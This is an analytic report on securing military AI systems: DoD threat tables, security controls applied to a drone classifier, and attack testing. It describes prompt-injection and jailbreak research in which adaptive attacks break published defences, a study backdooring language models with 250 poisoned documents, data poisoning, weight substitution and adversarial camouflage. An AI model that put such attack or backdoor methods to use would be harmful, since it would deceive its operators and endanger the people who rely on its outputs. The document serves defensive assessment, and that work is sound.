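Continued training after deployment, one entry on the list, exposes a model to poisoning again, as with the network monitor that retrains every night. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. Users fed it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day, according to CyberDefenders. The attackers could supply training data by talking to Tay, so they did not need to enter Microsoft's internal systems.

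### Monitoring

All three monitoring threats (evasion, chaff data and cost harvesting) also appear in the deployment table. The repetition is reasonable because here they target the monitoring as well as the model. DoD warns that an adversary can raise the cost of monitoring, "weaponizing the very function meant to detect malicious activity". For example, if a unit reviews every unusual query to its model, an enemy could send a million unusual but harmless ones. The reviewers would then have to fall behind or flag fewer queries, and either could let a real attack through.

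In some cases, DoD allows authorizing officials to accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if they justify the decision in the plan of action and in a formal exception to policy. An adversary who makes monitoring expensive enough gives the unit a reason to ask for that exception.

Monitoring also overlaps with deployment, because it takes place while the model is in use, and what the monitors find may lead the team to retrain the model. DoD acknowledges that the AI lifecycle "is not necessarily linear". A team could therefore use the monitoring table as a list of attacks on its monitors and read it together with the deployment table.

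### Sorting attacks by more than their stage

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five characteristics: the type of AI system, the stage of the lifecycle, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. They distinguish predictive systems, such as the vehicle detector, from generative ones, such as chatbots. In their scheme, the painted roof is an attack on the integrity of a predictive system in deployment. The attacker controls the truck's appearance and may have no access to the network. Their knowledge could range from almost nothing to a full copy of the weights.

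DoD's entry for the same attack is "Evade Model". The fuller description would help a unit more because it covers what the attacker needs, which the unit could then try to deny. The five characteristics also show the range of effects an attack can have. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so a unit that considered it only as a source of wrong answers would miss the possibility of a data leak.

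The NIST lifecycle runs from design and implementation through training and testing to deployment, while DoD's continues through monitoring to disposal. The longer lifecycle suits armed forces, which may keep a system for decades and sometimes lose it to the enemy. But NIST names testing as a separate stage, while no entry in DoD's threat tables mentions test data. An intruder could help a poisoned detector pass its tests by removing the launchers from the test images, without changing the training data or the model.

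In May 2025, NSA and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security that focuses on the data instead of the model. They call for assurance that nobody has tampered with the data at any point in the AI lifecycle, and they warn against malicious content and unintended duplicates or anomalies. The warning about duplicates is a useful addition to DoD's account of poisoning, which assumes an attacker. For example, if a faulty script copies the same desert picture into the training set a thousand times, the detector may become worse at finding trucks in snow. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, so a team using their taxonomy would have to account for such errors separately.

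NIST is already revising its taxonomy and announced a new draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, so anyone searching it for DoD's terms will need to use "SI" instead.

### Testing the map

An attacker who wants to defeat a ship detector might buy a commercial product that contains the same model, find out which categories it can report, train a proxy, test a camouflage pattern on the proxy, and then use the pattern at sea. DoD's deployment table lists each of these steps separately, although they make up one attack. It also lists misconfiguration, which is a condition that helps an attacker, and intellectual property theft, which is an outcome. If a team counted the entries it had covered, the number would mean little, because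 a single repair to access control might deal with several entries and leave evasion by camouflage as easy as before.

ATLAS reduces this confusion by filing each technique under a tactic, which shows whether it serves to gather information, prepare the attack or do the damage. DoD adopted many of the techniques but left out the tactics. Knowing the order of the steps helps a defender find the techniques that attacks depend on, which a flat list doesn't reveal. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, its team drew the flow of the attacks to find the "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries relied on. For the ship detector, one chokepoint might be the commercial product, which a navy could avoid by using a different model from the one on sale.

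DoD's tables also do not fully match its text. In its text on the development environment, DoD names evasion and attacks that infer whether particular records were in the training data, and refers readers to the tables for more information, but the development table includes neither. Both can matter before deployment. An intruder in the development environment could practise evasion on an unfinished model, and a contractor with access to the model but not its training data could try to find out what that data included. A team that worked only from the tables might put off both problems until the model was in the field, when changing it would cost more.

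The text on deployment covers data poisoning, drift and vulnerabilities in software libraries, but the deployment table lists none of them. The table's entries on continued training and eroded integrity are related to data poisoning, but only readers who already know the connection will recognise it.

DoD does not list the threats at decommissioning, either in a table or in prose. It does say that disposal must cover the model's data, weights, test results, containers and web applications, and that in the cloud the owner destroys stored data by destroying its encryption keys. An enemy who obtained an old drive with the weights of a retired detector would have full access to that model. If the developers trained its replacement on many of the same pictures, the enemy could use the old model to look for patterns that defeat the new one. The test results might be even more useful, because they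 record the conditions in which the detector failed.

The most serious omission for current systems is prompt injection. DoD's table has an entry for "injection attacks", which is broad enough to include it, but does not name or explain it. A security officer with a background in databases could read that entry, confirm that the software rejects malicious database commands, and conclude that the threat had been dealt with. The attack was well known when DoD issued version 2. Vassilev and colleagues had named both direct and indirect prompt injection four months earlier.

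DoD describes the tables as a "reasonable starting point" for authorizing officials and cybersecurity teams, not a complete analysis, and refers readers to the ATLAS website for more detailed descriptions. This is a fair answer to the objection that the tables are incomplete, since no printed list could keep up with a catalogue that changes every month, and a team that consulted ATLAS would find prompt injection there. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the tables mix steps, outcomes and conditions, because adding newer attacks would not sort the existing entries. A starting point also depends on teams adding to it, and DoD does not require them to record which release of ATLAS they consulted or which attacks they added.

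## Turning threats into security controls

Each of DoD's four threat tables comes with a list of controls. Each row gives a control's number and name, with one box for the infrastructure layer and one for the AI model. A cross in the model's box marks a control to consider when a team puts the model through Assess Only, while a cross in the infrastructure box concerns the host. Many rows have crosses in both boxes.

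| Stage | Entries | Infrastructure layer | AI model | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquisition and design | 15 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Development | 201 | 95 | 187 | 81 |
| Deployment | 122 | 70 | 105 | 53 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The development list is so long partly because 34 of its rows are SA-8, a control on security engineering principles, and its 33 enhancements. DoD marks all of these for the model alone, although some make little sense for a file of weights. "Partially ordered dependencies", for example, concerns how a program's modules rely on one another, and weights have no modules. Other controls are easy to apply to weights. Least privilege (AC-6) means that as few people as possible can open or change the file, whatever it contains.

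DoD attaches the controls to a stage rather than to particular threats. The deployment table gives one paragraph of general advice for all 23 threats. That paragraph names kinds of protection, such as configuration control and scanning, and cites five DoD instructions. The 122 controls follow in a separate list, so an officer has to work out which of them would stop an enemy from evading a model.

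### A classifier for a reconnaissance drone

Suppose a squadron flies a small reconnaissance drone with an image classifier on board. The classifier labels each vehicle as a launcher, a truck or something else. The squadron's developers started from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on military footage. Every month they retrain it on new footage that analysts have labelled.

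The squadron rates confidentiality as moderate. An enemy with the classifier's weights could test camouflage against them, but can already download the parent model and practise on that. The squadron rates integrity as high because a commander may send a convoy down a road where the classifier has reported only trucks. It rates availability as moderate because the crew can watch the video themselves if the classifier fails.

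Under the civilian high-water mark, the squadron would have to guard against an outage as if the crew could not fly without the classifier. CNSS keeps the three ratings separate (M-H-M), so availability stays moderate. This removes fewer controls than it might seem to, because CNSS ties many controls to more than one objective. For example, tamper resistance for components (SR-9) applies if any one of the three ratings is high.

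The integrity rating makes the most difference to the classifier. The CNSS baseline includes SI-7, the control on software and information integrity, from a moderate integrity rating upward. Only a high rating adds an automated response to integrity violations (SI-7(5)), code authentication (SI-7(15)) and a restriction of inputs to trusted sources and approved formats (SI-10(5)).

The squadron may have to raise the confidentiality rating once the classifier has been retrained. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), proposes a rule for models that handle sensitive information. A model that does not change during the exposure cannot leak the information later. If it does change, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive, because somebody may be able to extract what it learned. The parent model is public, but under this rule the classifier becomes as sensitive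 as the drone's footage after the first month of retraining. The developers could then no longer copy it back to an unclassified computer to work on it. The rule is strict, since a classifier with three labels probably reveals little about any one picture, but it gives data owners a default that DoD does not supply.

### Controls on how the developers make the model

**Provenance (SR-4)** is a maintained record of where a component and its data came from. For the classifier, the record should name the publisher and version of the parent model. For each month's footage, it should name the drone, the date and the analyst who labelled the pictures. An enhancement, SR-4(3), adds a check that the component is genuine and unaltered. The developers can do this by comparing the downloaded file with a fingerprint that the publisher has posted. A match shows that they have the file the publisher released,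 but not what data was used to make it. Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque". CNSS includes SR-4 at every rating, so the squadron has to keep the record, but for the parent model it will probably go back no further than the publisher.

**Developer testing and evaluation (SA-11)** requires a developer to test a component, keep the evidence and correct flaws. A buyer normally writes this duty into a contract. The publisher of a free model has no contract with the squadron, so the squadron's developers have to test the parent model as well as their own changes. One enhancement calls for static code analysis, in which a tool searches program code for mistakes without running it. DoD marks this enhancement for models too. The tool can examine the training program, and a similar scan can find executable code hidden in a model file, which some file formats allow. Neither will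 find a fault in the weights, because they are numbers rather than code. For a model, the useful parts of SA-11 are the behaviour tests and the threat modelling enhancement, SA-11(2), which DoD marks for the model alone.

**Configuration change control (CM-3)** requires somebody to review and approve each change before it takes effect and to keep a record of it. A reviewer can read a change to a program line by line, but retraining may alter almost every weight slightly, and the reviewer could learn nothing from a list of millions of small changes. The reviewer can still examine the new training pictures and any edits to the training program. The most informative document might be a list of test pictures that last month's model and this month's classify differently. If most of these are launchers that the new model labels as trucks, the reviewer has a reason to refuse the change. The development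 list also includes CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorize a change, so that one dishonest developer cannot replace the model alone.

**Software, firmware and information integrity (SI-7)** is a check for unauthorized changes. For a model, the usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The developers compute the hash when the model passes its tests and sign it with a secret key. Any computer that later loads the model can recompute the hash and compare the two. The host and the developers share this control, because the host runs the comparison and the developers supply the correct hash. DoD splits the control's enhancements between them oddly. It marks code authentication for the model only, though weights are not code. Cryptographic protection, SI-7(6), is marked for the infrastructure layer only, even though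 the model's developers are the ones who sign the weights.

### What input validation means for a picture

Information input validation (SI-10) requires a system to check that its input is valid. For example, a form that asks for a date can reject the word "Tuesday". The same kind of check can't rule out any grid of pixels the classifier might receive, because every possible grid is an image, even if it shows only static.

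CNSS defines the scope of SI-10 in terms of ordinary software attacks. The control covers any input that might carry an exploit crafted to run code or overflow a buffer (memory that a program has set aside for data). On the drone, a malformed image file could crash the program that decodes the video, so the program should check the size and format of each frame. The high integrity rating also brings in SI-10(5), which the squadron could meet by having the classifier accept frames only from the drone's own camera. An intruder could not then feed the classifier a recording of an empty road. But a launcher painted to look like a truck would pass all these checks, because the picture is well formed and comes from a trusted camera.

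The squadron could extend "valid" to mean "similar to the training pictures" and add a filter that flags unfamiliar frames. This would help with snow or a cracked lens. But a reconnaissance drone is meant to find things nobody has seen before, and a strict filter would discard the first picture of a new type of launcher. A loose filter would let most camouflage through. An enemy who knows about the filter can also design a pattern that passes it.

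It might be more useful to use the filter to choose who looks at a picture than to decide whether the system accepts it. The software could crop or blur a frame slightly and run the classifier again. If the label changes, for example from "truck" to "launcher", the frame goes to an analyst. This would fit SI-10(3), which calls for predictable behaviour when an input is invalid and which DoD marks for the model in deployment. The review takes analysts' time, and an enemy could use up that time with decoys.

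The assessor's questions in SAFE-AI do not resolve the problem. Under SI-10, Kressel and colleagues ask how the owner knows that nobody has tampered with the model or its weights, and suggest hashes as the answer, but tampering is a matter for SI-7. The other questions mostly concern filters for prompts to language models, so a squadron could answer every question without considering camouflage.

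### Output, monitoring, theft and failure

**Information output filtering (SI-15)** checks that a program's output matches what its users expect. A filter could reject a label that is not on the list, or a confidence score above 100 per cent. It could not reject "truck" as a label for a launcher, because "truck" is a valid label. The filter could also compare labels across frames. If the classifier detects a launcher for forty frames and then a truck in the same place for the next ten, at least one of the labels is wrong. Paint patterns may fool the classifier from some angles and not others, so this check could catch evasion that no single frame would reveal. CNSS adds SI-15 to the baseline at moderate and high integrity as a defence against skilled, persistent attackers.

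**System monitoring (SI-4)** looks for signs of attack and unauthorized use. On a server, this means watching connections and accounts. For a model, Kressel and colleagues suggest that the owner compare its answers with a set of test data labelled by people. The owner then judges how serious any deviation is, traces its source and alerts the security office. This is one of the few complete answers in their question sets, which mostly leave blanks for the owner to fill. The squadron could also compare the classifier's labels with those of analysts who watch a sample of each flight. A sudden fall in reported launchers might be due to poisoning, new camouflage or the enemy moving its launchers away.

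In **tainting (SI-20)**, the defender plants a marker in its own data so that it can recognize a stolen copy. The developers could train the classifier to give a peculiar answer to a few secret pictures, such as labelling a photograph of a piano as a launcher. If a model found on a captured computer gave the same answers, the squadron would know where it came from. No CNSS baseline includes SI-20, but DoD lists it for models in both development and deployment. Tainting does not prevent theft, and it works only if the squadron can query the stolen copy. Because the marker is in effect a backdoor, the developers would have to tell whoever tests the model for backdoors about it. They should also check every month that retraining has not erased it.

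**Fail in known state (SC-24)** means that a system that fails enters a condition its owner chose in advance. If the classifier's program crashes, the drone could send unlabelled video with a warning that the classifier is off. An empty screen without a warning would be worse, because the crew might take it to mean an empty road. A classifier that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to handle, because no component of the system registers a failure. SC-24 helps here only if monitoring supplies a trigger, such as a set number of disagreements with analysts in one flight. The squadron must also decide what to fall back on. Last month's model is the obvious choice, and DoD lists keeping earlier configurations, CM-2(3), in both development and deployment, but that model is also compromised if an attacker began poisoning the footage three months ago.

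### Poisoned footage

An analyst working for the enemy could label launchers under striped tarpaulins as trucks. Access controls would not prevent this, because the analyst has permission to label pictures. SR-4 records who supplied each label, which will help investigators afterwards. SI-7 protects saved labels from changes, so it preserves the false ones too. It also confirms that the finished model is intact, because the model's weights are exactly those that training produced.

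The controls that might stop the attack are SA-11, CM-3 and SI-4, all of which depend on comparing the model's answers with correct ones. A second analyst who relabels a random sample might notice the false labels, but if only a few dozen of that month's pictures show striped tarpaulins, the sample and the test set may both contain none. Kressel and colleagues state that the data an owner uses as a baseline for validation may be incomplete or unrepresentative, in which case the checks that rely on it fail.

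Monthly retraining also gives the enemy a way to poison the model without an accomplice, because the new training pictures show the enemy's own vehicles. If the enemy parks convincing decoys in the open for several weeks, honest analysts may label them as launchers, and the classifier will learn to identify launchers by features that only the decoys have. The provenance record would be flawless, because the squadron's own drone took every picture. No control in DoD's lists deals with this directly. The squadron could delay using new footage until other intelligence has confirmed the labels, but the model would then always be somewhat out of date.

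### Altered weights and a missing row

A technician at the airfield replaces the weights file on the drone's memory card between flights. The substitute works normally except that it labels launchers marked with a white stripe as trucks. Restricting who may change the system (CM-5) makes this harder, and encrypting stored data may too, but a technician who maintains the drone may have legitimate access to the card. Integrity checking (SI-7) fits this attack best. When the drone starts, it checks the file against the signed hash, finds a mismatch, refuses to load the file and sends unlabelled video instead.

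DoD's deployment list omits SI-7, the integrity control, even though "erode model integrity" is one of the threats in the deployment table. The development list contains SI-7 and eight of its enhancements, while the deployment list skips from SI-6 to SI-10. The lists do not appear to be cumulative, because DoD repeats dozens of controls in both, including SI-4, SI-15, SI-20 and SC-24, and this repetition would be pointless if development controls carried over to deployment.

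The drone's integrity rating is high, so the CNSS baseline requires SI-7 even if DoD's table omits it, and the squadron cannot remove the control while someone could still alter the weights. A low-integrity system lacks this protection because the baseline includes SI-7 only from moderate integrity upwards. The more likely failure is that nobody checks the weights because each team follows its own list. The host's administrators apply SI-7 to the operating system, as they do on every computer, while the model's developers follow DoD's deployment list, which has no integrity check. Neither team adds the weights to the files that the drone checks at start-up. A line in the security plan requiring that step would prevent the failure.

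The deployment list also omits SA-11 and CM-3, which appear only in the development list, and SR-4, which appears only in the acquisition list. These omissions matter mainly if the squadron treats monthly retraining as maintenance of a deployed classifier rather than as a return to the earlier stages, with new data to acquire and a new model to test. The deployment list has no controls from the audit family either, which covers logs, although investigators would need logs to find out when the technician changed the file. The ordinary baseline again supplies these audit controls.

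With SI-7 in place, the remaining risk lies mainly with the people and machines that produce the signature. Someone who alters the weights before the developers sign them, or who steals the signing key, can give the drone a corrupt model with a valid hash. Two-person authorization reduces this risk but does not remove it, since two people can collude.

### A painted launcher

In evasion, the enemy repaints a launcher so that the classifier labels it a truck. The enemy does this without accessing the squadron's systems or files, so SR-4, CM-3 and SI-7 help only by keeping the model as it was when the developers tested it. SA-11 helps if the tests included painted vehicles. SI-10 and SI-15 help if the squadron interprets them broadly, as repeated checks on altered frames and on sequences of labels. SI-4 can reveal the problem after analysts have noticed some of the misses.

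No control eliminates the remaining risk, but the squadron can limit its consequences, for instance by forbidding commanders to treat a road as clear based only on the classifier's output. None of the nine controls examined here requires such a rule about how the classifier is used. An authorizing official who saw only a list of completed controls would not learn how much depends on the rule.

### SAFE-AI's more direct links

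SAFE-AI, a MITRE work product by Kressel and colleagues, appeared in April 2025, three months before version 2 of the tailoring guide. It does not represent government policy and is not among DoD's references. SAFE-AI starts from 40 threats and concerns. For each one, it gives a related technique, nearly always from ATLAS, lists the relevant SP 800-53 controls, and describes the risk that remains. It divides a system into four elements (environment, platform, model and data), where DoD has two. Listing data separately is useful for the drone because the labelled footage needs protection from the day an analyst saves it, months before it affects a model.

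Five of the 40 rows concern the attacks on the classifier. The table combines the controls from all four elements.

| Threat in SAFE-AI | Controls | Stated residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | AC-14, CM-7, SC-7, SC-8, SI-4, SI-10 | The data used for comparison may be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| Model poisoning | SR-3 | Insiders; attacks may escape even vigilant monitoring and testing |
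| Loss of models, including corruption | AC-3, AC-5, AC-6, AU-2, AU-3, CM-5, CM-7, SC-24, SC-37, SI-20 | Insiders; tampering may go undetected |
| Evade AI model | AC-2(12), AC-4(15), SI-10 | Carefully crafted input is difficult to prevent |
| Physical breaches | SR-9 | The same as for systems without AI |

The residual-risk column is the biggest improvement on DoD's tables, because it gives the authorizing official a first description of the remaining risk. The links also help with tailoring, since an owner would struggle to argue that a control addresses no risk without knowing which attacks it is meant to counter.

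The links between threats and controls vary in quality. Two of the three controls against evasion are designed for an attacker on the network. AC-2(12) monitors accounts for unusual activity, and AC-4(15) checks for information that should not pass between security domains. Neither stops an enemy from painting a launcher's roof to deceive the classifier. The row on physical breaches mentions patches that deceive a classifier, but its one control protects the squadron's equipment from tampering, which does not include the enemy's launcher. The claim that the remaining risk is the same as for systems without AI is wrong in this case, because the paint has no effect on a drone that only transmits video.

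The row on lost or corrupted models omits SI-7, the control that would detect the technician's substitution, even though it includes a warning that tampering may go undetected. SI-7 appears in another row, on backdoors and malware, but a squadron that looked up only the first row would miss it. The more direct mapping therefore has a gap in nearly the same place as DoD's. The full list of 100 controls also leaves out SA-11 and SI-15. The framework seems to draw heavily on work on civilian office systems, which may explain why it fits a drone loosely. Its entry on evasion warns about forms that reach a model without an "IRS gatekeeper", and another entry discusses a Google product that reads documents.

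Still, readers can find these errors because Kressel and colleagues linked specific controls to specific attacks. DoD's lists contain no such links to check. A squadron could use both approaches by choosing controls from the CNSS baseline and DoD's lists, then writing its own version of the SAFE-AI table for the classifier. The row for altered weights would list SI-7, the file it covers and when the drone checks that file. The row for evasion would list the rule about clear roads.

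Such a table would still contain only predictions about what each control does, and somebody has to carry out the attacks to test them. Ready-made help for this is still limited. MITRE (2026) has developed playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems and plans to release the code publicly, but the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, which would not help the squadron test attacks that use paint.

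## Testing whether a model resists attack

An authorizing official may receive three kinds of evidence. A control assessment shows that a safeguard is in place, for example that a server checks the fingerprint of a model's weights before loading them. A scan report compares the system with lists of known flaws. An attack test records what happened when somebody tried to defeat the model, and it is the only one of the three that measures resistance.

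The headquarters that uses the language model to summarize captured documents might add a filter to screen each document for planted instructions. An assessor can confirm that the filter is switched on, and a scanner can confirm that its software is up to date, but neither check measures how often a planted instruction gets past it.

### What DoD asks for

DoD asks for all three kinds of evidence, but in very uneven detail. It lists control assessments (CA-2) for both the model and its host, but is most specific about scanning. It says early checks should include vulnerability scans for entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register of flaws in software products. DoD suggests that identifying the right CVEs helps give officials "a full understanding of the risks and vulnerabilities in model use".

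That seems too hopeful, since the register has no entry for a paint pattern or for a model the unit trained last month. DoD does add that scanning is only one element of risk management.

The main control for measuring a model's resistance to attack is penetration testing (CA-8), in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. DoD lists it for both models and the infrastructure layer, but only during development. It lists vulnerability scanning (RA-5) only for deployment and monitoring, although its text also calls for scans during development. A team that followed only the lists would attack its model before fielding it and only scan it afterwards.

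DoD also requires "rigorous" testing to ensure that a model performs within accepted limits, but this requirement concerns accuracy more than resistance to attack. DoD doesn't specify how many attacks testers should try, how skilled they should be, or what rate of successful attacks should keep a model out of service.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Even if testers plant instructions in 300 documents and the headquarters' model ignores every one, the true success rate of such attacks may be above zero. If each attack has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. At any higher rate, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of failed attacks gives nearly the same answer.

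| Attacks tried, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Successes in 10,000 attacks at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 13.3% | 1,330 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A 1% bound on the attack success rate can still allow many successful attacks. If the model handles 10,000 queries a day and an enemy has planted text in the material behind all of them, a 1% success rate means 100 successes a day. The enemy may need only one, if the aim is to keep a particular bridge out of a particular summary. At the same rate, an enemy who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

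The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick may provide little more evidence than one trial, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest. The bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, so if they wrote every planted instruction in English, they have learned very little about instructions in Russian.

An adaptive enemy undermines the 1% figure more than either of these problems does. The figure is an average over the testers' attacks, and it would predict the enemy's success only if the enemy picked attacks at random from the same collection. A competent enemy discards the attacks that fail and refines the ones that nearly work. If 99 attacks in 100 fail, the enemy can find the hundredth and use it every time, so the success rate in the field could be close to 100% even though the testers measured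 1% correctly.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated one. Nasr and colleagues instead used methods that revised each attack in response to the results, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

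Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they target, broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep a model on its user's task by marking or repeating the trusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Among the filters that run separately from the model, the most resistant still let through 71% of attacks.

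On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. There were several hundred participants, so a unit that hires three testers for a week can't expect to find as much.

The attackers had advantages that an enemy may lack. They had ample computing power, and for some filters they could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who leaves a doctored document in an abandoned bunker may never learn how the model responded, although an enemy with a copy of the model could practise on that. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable between defences. A figure of 95% therefore does not predict how often attacks would succeed against a particular military system, but the results give officials good reason to discount a low attack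 success rate measured with a fixed list of attacks.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Backdoors are even harder to test for, because testers rarely know the trigger. Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models require more poisoned documents to compromise. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger.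 One hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Inspecting a random sample is unlikely to reveal such a small share of poisoned documents. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if all of them were as long as the poisoned ones. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A supplier who had vetted 99.99% of the training set would still have about 15,000 unvetted documents, some sixty times as many as the attack needed.

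Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase instead, so a tester who sent only such requests would probably have passed it.

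This finding has limits. Operators would soon notice a model that produced gibberish, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial ones. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study also covered only language models, so the figure of 250 can't be applied to pictures of vehicles. Still, the study weakens the argument that an enormous training set makes a model safe from poisoning.

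### Printed patches and camouflage

Physical attacks are harder to study than text attacks because researchers have to print the pattern, attach it to something and photograph it. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2021) tested printed patches with three real cars, filmed from above in a car park and a side street. The patches cut the detector's average confidence that a car was present to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the type of patch.

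Patterns laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches in digital trials but worse outdoors, so the digital results were misleading about which attack posed the greater threat. The outdoor trials did not include a meaningless printed pattern for comparison. In the digital trials, random patterns cut the scores by between 22% and 51%, so part of the outdoor effect may have come from putting any large sheet of paper on a car.

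Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared adversarial patches with plain patches of the same size in simulation. Against vehicle detectors, between half and nine tenths of the adversarial patches' apparent success came from the mere presence of an object of that size. A contractor's finding that a patch fooled a detector 5% of the time therefore means very little without the result for a plain patch.

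They then printed their decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it, at distances scaled to imitate a camera overhead. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, the decal never worked. By the formula above, this puts the success rate below 13.3%. The rate in simulation had been 12.1%, so the experiment could not distinguish an attack that fails in the physical world from one that works as well there as in simulation, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence is arguably weaker still, because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 35%.

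The conditions of a test matter as much as the number of trials. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, the decal defeated one model in 69% of cases at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres, and in 4% at 50 to 63 metres. An official who saw only the second figure might approve the model for a drone that flies at the lower altitudes.

A weak attack can also make a model look strong. One of the models that Shrestha and colleagues attacked seemed nearly immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. They then found that their attack software had been working badly, and after they repaired it, the rate against the same model rose to 5.9%. A commercial testing team that gets 0.5% has little reason to look for faults in its own attack.

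More recent military work has concentrated on patterns that look less odd. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, which a team from the German research organization Fraunhofer presented at a military communications conference in May 2026, describes splinter-style camouflage with a layout that software optimized against a person detector. Unlike the outdoor car tests, the team's tests compared the optimized pattern with a random one in the same colours. On computer-generated people wearing night colours, the detector's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds and locates them) was 0.70 with the random pattern and 0.26 with the optimized one. The patterns also worked, to varying degrees, against related detectors not used in their design. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so mud or faded dye might do the same, but the team left physical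 trials for later.

The digital evidence for these attacks is much better than the physical evidence. Published field tests are too few and too small to establish whether printed patterns pose a serious or a minor threat to a military detector that has not been tested against them.

### Whether test results can support an authorization

Sceptics argue that tests can't show that a model resists attack, at least where the enemy adapts. An authorizing official accepts a risk of roughly known size, but no number of failed attacks can measure the risk from an attack nobody has thought of. Nasr and colleagues hold that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On this view, a record of passed tests is worse than no record, because it makes an official more likely to approve the system.

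Defenders of testing reply that authorization has never required proof that a system is secure. Penetration testers don't find every vulnerability in an ordinary network either, and officials approve networks because other defences and continuous monitoring cover some of what the testers missed. If an attack has to pass three independent barriers that each miss one attack in ten, only one in a thousand gets through.

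That last figure depends on the barriers failing independently, and barriers of the same kind tend to fail together. When Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, their adaptive attacks still got past all of them. They grant that filters are cheap to install and stop unsophisticated attackers, so filters are still worth having. The reply is much stronger for barriers that don't have to recognize the attack. If the summarizing model has no means of sending messages, no planted instruction can make it send one. If an analyst reads the original of every document that concerns a planned target, the analyst has a fair chance of noticing a missing bridge.

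Monitoring is less dependable than its defenders suggest, because it normally detects strange behaviour in a model only after some attacks have succeeded. This is tolerable when the enemy attacks often and each success does little damage. But an enemy with a good camouflage pattern or a working backdoor has strong reason to save it for the first night of a war, leaving nothing for monitoring to detect before then.

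So the reply is probably right about a model that drafts supply requests, whose mistakes somebody can reverse, but wrong about one whose first serious error could kill people. For the second kind of model, the official would do better to limit what it may decide than to rely on its test scores. Both kinds are still worth testing because even one successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, though 300 failed attacks are only weak evidence that a model is secure. When a report lists no successful attacks, the official should ask how long the testers tried, whether they knew how the defences worked, and whether they could see the results of one attempt before making the next.

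### Who tests, and by what standard

DoD's published rules leave most of this testing unspecified. For test requirements, the tailoring guide refers readers to DoDI 5000.89, a general instruction on test and evaluation from November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. In July 2025 DoD still described further test manuals from its research and engineering office as forthcoming. Its guidebook on cyber testing during development requires a smart-card login. DoD keeps a catalogue of AI assurance tools and tells development teams to use them, but notes that they do not yet replace the ordinary scanners on the host.

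DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, has worked on the problem for longer. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, funded theory, new defences and shared software to test them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) followed in 2025 and aimed to build a red team able to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. This shift in emphasis from inventing defences to attacking fielded systems fits the experimental record, in which defences that looked good have repeatedly failed against competent attackers.

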